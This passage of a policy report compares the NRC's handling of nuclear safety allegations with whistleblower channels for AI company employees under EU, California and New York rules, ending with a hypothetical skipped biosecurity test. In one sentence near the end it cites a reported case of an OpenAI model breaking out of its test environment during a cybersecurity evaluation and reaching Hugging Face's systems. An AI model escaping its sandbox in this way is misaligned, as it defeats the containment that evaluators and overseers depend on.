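The rule on contacting allegers may have mattered most, because Jasinski could have given the NRC names. The agency has since relaxed the rule, and staff now respect a request for no contact unless public safety is at stake. But a board that thought the allegation posed no immediate problem, as the 2007 board did, might still not contact the alleger.

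The NRC rejected POGO's main proposal. In the 2010 directive, it replaced "as many allegations as possible" with a policy of requesting information on "selected allegations, if appropriate." The new wording is more cautious, but the agency had said at the 2009 meeting that it was affirming its policy of asking companies for information. It did not report in 2024 what share of allegations it handled this way, so it is hard to tell whether its practice changed as much as its wording.

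POGO also warned that staff were using old, unsubstantiated cases to discredit new allegers, as the engineer at Peach Bottom had nearly done. It wanted the NRC to compare the scope of earlier cases with new ones but ignore whether it had substantiated the earlier ones. That would have helped Jasinski, but it would also discard useful information when an earlier investigation had been thorough.

### Who checks the NRC's work

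The Inspector General's detailed inquiry into Peach Bottom examined the handling of a single complaint, so it can't show how often the same mistakes happen elsewhere. It does show that staff can meet their deadlines and still get the answer wrong. The first board met within two days of the region receiving the letter, though the rules allowed 30, and the whole case took less than five months.

The NRC team's review gives limited evidence of practice across the agency. In 2007 the region that oversaw Peach Bottom held about 350 board meetings. Boards that met to review companies' answers found five answers inadequate enough to formally request more information. None of the four regions routinely brought a company's answer back to the board, so in most cases the technical staff decided whether it was good enough.

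After Peach Bottom, the other three regions also re-examined how they had handled allegations. The region covering the western states reviewed two years of cases and recommended that staff document more fully how they had resolved each concern. Reviews like this could reveal missed concerns, but the regions were checking their own work.

NRC staff also assess the programme regularly and review how state regulators handle complaints about nuclear materials. In 2024 they examined 85 of the 182 allegations received by 13 state programmes and found that the states had generally responded promptly and appropriately.

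The Inspector General is a more independent check but has limited capacity. In the six months to March 2026, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) issued four audit and evaluation reports under what it called "constrained resources." The four reports covered both the NRC and a separate board that oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites.

### The 2026 reorganisation

The reorganisation planned for 2026 would break up the Office of Enforcement, split its allegations staff between two offices, and put both the allegation programme and the Office of Investigations under a new Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector.

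In *Changes Ahead*, the NRC said it was seeking the efficiencies envisaged in the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear development, and in Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump ordered the agency to reform. It wanted to bring licensing and inspection closer together and make one office accountable for each area of its work. It justified the changes for investigators by saying that about 70% of their effort already went to reactors. It expected dispersing the enforcement and allegations staff to help them work with inspectors and licensing staff.

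Peach Bottom provides some support for this reasoning. In the same week, the agency had an allegation about sleeping guards at the plant and a team of security inspectors there, but failed to connect the two. An office in charge of both allegations and inspections might be less likely to repeat that mistake.

The change would also end the separation between the investigators and the managers who oversee the plants, because both would report to the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. If investigators found that a company had broken a rule for years, their finding would also show that the chief's inspectors had missed it. The chief would also manage the programme through which NRC employees formally disagree with the agency's decisions. The Inspector General would still investigate misconduct by NRC staff, but missing a problem is not necessarily misconduct.

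It is unclear how much of this the NRC had done by October 2026. In April it hoped to finish by mid-summer, while the earlier report in POWER gave the end of September. In June the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) still named the Office of Enforcement as the publisher of a recent report. This is weak evidence that the office still existed in June, since the report covered 2025 and the office may have been finishing its old work.

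In March, *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the NRC was also close to final plans for cutting both safety and security inspections. Three anonymous NRC employees said the agency's leaders described the wider reorganisation as a "flattening" to increase efficiency. Staff saw it more as a bureaucratic and political change than as a change to their daily work.

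The cuts could affect workers who raise concerns more than the new reporting lines would. With fewer inspections, the NRC would have fewer chances to follow up an allegation during a visit it was already making, and less time to check what companies tell it. It would have to rely more on companies' answers, as it did at Peach Bottom.

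## What could a regulator of AI developers take from the NRC's process?

A regulator of AI developers could copy much of the NRC's allegation process without new legislation. The NRC wrote its own rules for logging a concern, convening a board and replying to the alleger, and another agency could do the same. It would be much harder to copy the NRC's means of checking whether a concern is valid, or its power over the company if it is. As of late 2026, an employee who reports a danger at an AI company to California's Attorney General has some legal protection, but the state's AI law doesn't require the Attorney General to investigate or reply.

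### Where an AI company's employee can report

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against broad confidentiality agreements. The signatories added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but that the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

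Since then, the European Union, California and New York have each created channels for reporting, or passed laws to do so.

| Recipient | Who can report | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | People professionally connected to the AI providers it oversees | Keep identities confidential and give progress updates, by its own commitment |
| California Attorney General | Employees who suspect a violation, and safety staff who see a catastrophic risk | Refer hotline calls to the right authority and publish yearly figures from 2027 |
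| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public, about critical safety incidents | Review developers' reports; reviewing the public's is optional |
| New York's new AI office, from January 2027 | Developers and the public, about critical safety incidents | The same |

The EU channel opened in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous, attach documents, and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Legal protection against retaliation was due to follow on 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, 2025, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*), so at first users depended mainly on anonymity. Members of the public have a separate channel, the European Commission's *AI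 Act Complaints Tool*, and must give their names.

The EU's general Whistleblowing Directive gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* cites these limits as a precedent. But a directive binds member states, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the limits may not apply to the Office. In its description of the Office's reporting tool, the Commission promises updates but doesn't say when they will come.

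California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers companies that train "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The act limits catastrophic risks to a few kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53.

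The Attorney General runs a general whistleblower hotline and must refer calls to the appropriate authority for possible investigation, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI. SB 53 sets no deadline for examining a report. LawAI also points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee could therefore be fully protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, but the office receiving the report would have no obvious way to act on it.

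New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write the detailed rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's whistleblower protections with New York's register of developers. The New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no whistleblower clause. AI workers in New York still have some protection. LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and warnings of serious public danger.

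Congress had passed no equivalent federal law by early November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

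The bill would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger, without requiring the danger to meet California's threshold of 50 casualties. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Legal 500 describes the bill's purpose as protecting employees from retaliation, so passing it would not by itself require any agency to investigate the danger.

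A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further on oversight. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it would require developers of the most powerful systems to report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) found support in both parties for compulsory safety rules. On 1 December, however, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear.

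### Receiving and judging reports

The NRC gives each allegation to a named coordinator and accepts it even if the evidence is weak. At Millstone, information about the Unit 1 pool was spread across several offices by mid-1995, which showed the need for someone to bring reports together. LawAI's comments on a California policy report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), suggested that handling disclosures well may matter even more than protecting the people who make them, and proposed a designated government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers.

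California's Attorney General and New York's new office could each appoint a coordinator now. The Attorney General could also invite reports of dangers below the catastrophic threshold, such as a danger to 49 people, but only the legislature can extend SB 53's protection to people who report them. LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage reports, because employees would have to estimate the casualties from a new and uncertain risk.

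Accepting every concern takes staff time. The NRC has acted on only about a fifth of the reactor allegations it has closed in recent years, so an AI regulator should expect to examine many reports that lead to no action.

The NRC's 30-day target for the first board meeting on an allegation comes from an internal directive approved by the head of its enforcement office. A state agency could likewise set its own deadline. A deadline might have shortened Galatis's four-month wait in 1994, but it would not guarantee a good decision. In the Peach Bottom case, the board met within two days, but staff still closed a complaint that proved partly valid.

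A board also needs people who can judge the concern. LawAI says California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services both need access to specialised expertise. Lawyers could decide whether a developer had broken its commitments, but they would struggle to judge how much a missing test mattered for safety. The board might also have to decide faster than the NRC does, because a developer can release a model within days of a disputed test.

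### Asking the company about itself

The case of the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom showed the risk of accepting a company's answer about itself. An AI regulator could immediately adopt the NRC's limits on asking a company about an allegation. It might need them more than the NRC does, because even a vague question could reveal who complained if only a few people know whether a test took place.

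LawAI thinks companies can probably work out who used their anonymous internal channels, especially if only safety staff have access. It notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

If the regulator doesn't ask the company, it needs another way to check the claim. The NRC can send an inspector, but SB 53 provides no inspectors and no right to enter a developer's offices or examine its systems. Those powers would require new legislation. Until then, the Attorney General would have to rely on documents from the employee, the company's published statements and whatever the office could obtain through its general legal powers.

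The Attorney General could better protect employees' identities without a new law. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests but allows the Attorney General to share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not require the same consideration for the employee's identity. The office could adopt the NRC's practice of removing names from documents where practical before sharing them.

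### Complaints about the regulator

The NRC sends allegations about its own employees to the Inspector General, whose inquiries into Millstone and Peach Bottom exposed failures by the agency's staff.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates a separate route for complaints about the officials who receive reports. An agency could choose to send these complaints to an existing state watchdog and keep them out of its managers' meetings. A dedicated inspector with a protected budget and guaranteed access to files would require legislation. In the meantime, the agency could record who received each report and what they did with it, so that an investigator could later determine what officials knew.

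### Patterns, replies and published counts

The NRC tracks allegations by site, and at Saint Lucie the allegations were an early sign of the chilled work environment. An AI regulator could start a similar database now, but it would have fewer companies to compare. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as subject to SB 53's heavier duties, though that count may be out of date. The regulator could still compare a company's new allegations with its earlier ones and notice when several employees described the same fault.

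In California, safety staff report catastrophic risks to the Attorney General, while developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The two agencies could agree to share a log of these reports.

A regulator would find it harder to obtain figures on concerns that employees raise inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses, but it doesn't require developers to give the state the figures. NRC staff's figures had a similar gap after Millstone. New York's office can consider extra reporting requirements under its rulemaking power, so it might be able to ask for these figures. California would probably have to amend its law to get them.

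Replying to employees would be much easier. SB 53 already requires a large developer to send monthly updates to an employee who uses its internal channel, but the Attorney General doesn't have to update an employee who goes to the state. The AI Whistleblower Initiative warns that leaving insiders "up in the air" could lead them to make undesirable public disclosures.

A regulator could adopt the NRC's practice of writing back to employees to restate their concerns, and add an inbox like the EU's so that its staff could question anonymous employees. The NRC can't do this when a caller leaves no contact details. At Peach Bottom, follow-up questions might have produced the names of witnesses.

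From January 2027, California's Attorney General must also publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The act doesn't require a count of reports the office received but never reviewed. The Attorney General could publish that number voluntarily, along with the numbers of open, closed and confirmed cases. Separate totals for each company, like the NRC's for each plant, might help an employer identify who made a report, so statewide totals would be safer. New York's annual reports, which begin in 2028, must cover safety incidents but need not count employees' concerns.

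### Could a published safety framework serve as a licensing basis?

At Millstone, the NRC could compare what the operators did with the cooling times in the plant's safety analysis. The closest equivalent in AI is the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California and New York both require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. A framework can therefore serve as a basis for enforcement, though a weaker one than a reactor's licensing basis.

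The main weakness is that developers decide what to promise. The NRC had reviewed and approved the analysis that contained Unit 1's 250-hour wait, but a developer's framework doesn't need approval from either state. A company that promises a specific test for every model risks a penalty if it skips one. Promising only "appropriate" testing carries much less risk, so the penalties could encourage vague commitments. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which might limit this if its office enforces the requirement.

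Developers can also change their commitments more freely than Northeast Utilities could. Section 50.59 required the company to evaluate changes before making them and to seek approval for some. An AI developer that materially changes its framework only has to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The public can criticise the change, but neither state law provides a way to block it.

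Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's office can consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. It might use that power to obtain unredacted copies and a dated record of changes.

An AI developer's framework has the practical advantage of being a single document on the company's website, whereas Unit 1's licensing basis was scattered. But compliance would be a poor guide to safety, as it was for fuel pools, because two developers could fully comply with their own frameworks even if one were much stricter than the other.

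### Would embedded evaluators resemble resident inspectors?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a developer could see test results and arguments that never appear in published reports, much as resident inspectors can watch daily work at a nuclear plant.

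Daily access was not enough at Millstone, where the resident inspectors did not know the relevant parts of the safety analysis. To avoid the same mistake, evaluators would need the company's current framework, including any unpublished changes, and instructions to compare it with what the company was doing. They would also need someone outside the company to whom they could report any mismatch.

Resident inspectors work for the NRC, the agency that licenses the plant. Embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company under its voluntary commitment, which makes them more like Little Harbor, the consultancy that Northeast Utilities hired. But Little Harbor also reported to the NRC, which decided when the consultancy's oversight could end. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt similar terms by contract, but they would need a public agency willing to receive the evaluators' findings.

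The evaluators would also need legal protection. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation for making reports or for helping a government investigation. An evaluator that told the Attorney General about a skipped test might lose its contract and have no remedy under the act.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 included a more formal outside check. It required independent audits from 2030, but the bill's sponsors removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The FRONTIER Act would bring back outside review at the federal level.

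### The case for and against the nuclear model

Sayidali and colleagues make the strongest case for accepting concerns that don't involve a violation. They cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might not have been able to identify a violation, so it is unclear whether current whistleblower law would have protected them. A process like the NRC's would at least let the regulator's staff accept such a warning and judge its seriousness.

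LawAI's argument about handling reports also supports the nuclear model. Protecting employees from retaliation can encourage them to speak up, but it does little for public safety if nobody promptly examines their concerns, as Galatis's case showed.

The strongest objection is that the NRC can draw on established engineering. Its staff could calculate how quickly the Unit 1 pool would heat up and compare the result with a temperature limit. LawAI describes AI risks as novel and probabilistic, and says it is extremely difficult to determine the potential harm. Even a competent AI regulator might therefore close many cases without knowing whether the employee was right.

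Another objection is cost, particularly for smaller developers. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, and while narrowing SB 53 it raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. AI models also change much faster than reactor designs, and the act's main definitions may soon cover the wrong models, so the legislature told the state's technology department to review those definitions every year.

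These objections apply mainly to licensing and inspecting AI developers as the NRC does nuclear plants. They apply less to appointing a coordinator for employee allegations, setting a deadline and replying in writing. These steps cost relatively little and would be useful even while experts disagree about the danger.

### A skipped test, from report to penalty

Suppose a large California developer has published a framework that requires it to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. On 1 March 2027 the company releases a model without running the test. A week later, an engineer on its evaluation team tells the Attorney General. If the office followed the NRC's procedure, it would run into these gaps in SB 53:

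| Date | Step | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Take the report and explain how far the office can protect the engineer's identity | Rule: confidentiality when the office shares the report |
| By 13 March | Log each concern and look for an immediate danger | Rule: a duty to do either. Power: to make the company withdraw the model or run the test |
| By 7 April | Hold the first board meeting | Rule: a deadline and a requirement for technical members |
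| After the meeting | Find out what the framework required on 1 March | Record: a dated history of changes, filed with the state |
| After the meeting | Check whether the test took place | Record: a duty to keep test results. Power: inspection |
| At closure | Decide the case and write to the engineer | Rule: a duty to reply. Power: to order a correction |

The engineer would not have to show that the missing test could lead to 50 casualties. The developer would violate SB 53 by breaking its own framework, so any of its employees could report the breach with legal protection if they had reasonable cause to believe it had happened. But the developer might not have to tell the state anything, because a skipped test is not in itself a critical safety incident and the 15-day incident-reporting deadline would not apply.

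Before contacting the company, the coordinator could compare two public documents, the company's framework and its report on the model. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If the report omitted the biological test, that would support the engineer's account. If the company claimed in the report that it had run the test, it might also have made a false statement. An inspector at Unit 1 would have needed the operators' logs for a comparable check. The comparison might fail if the company had redacted details of its biological tests to protect public safety.

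The published framework could also be out of date. Suppose managers removed the test requirement on 27 February. They would have until 29 March to publish the change, so the website could still show the old requirement on 8 March. The company could argue that it had followed its new framework, while the Attorney General could argue that the published version still applied. The act doesn't specify which version counts. If developers had to file each change with the state on the day they made it, the board could at least see what had changed and when.

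The board would then have to decide whether to ask the company about the test. Under the NRC's conditions, it probably shouldn't, because few people would know about the omission and senior managers might have approved it. But without inspectors, the board might have to ask anyway. It could request all the test records for several recent models, which would draw less attention to the engineer. If the office sued, it could demand documents through the court, but by then the model might have been in use for months.

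If the Attorney General proved the violation, a court could impose a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the violation's severity. SB 53 does not provide for ordering the developer to withdraw the model or run the missing test. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine providers that refuse.

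In New York, the new office's channel for reporting incidents would not suit the engineer's report well, because no incident had occurred. The state's attorney general could still sue the developer for failing to follow its own framework.

If the California developer fired the engineer, the engineer could sue. If the engineer showed that the report contributed to the firing, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway. According to LawAI, the state could fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation. A contractor who ran the same tests and made the same report would probably have no protection under SB 53, unless a court counted the contractor as an employee.
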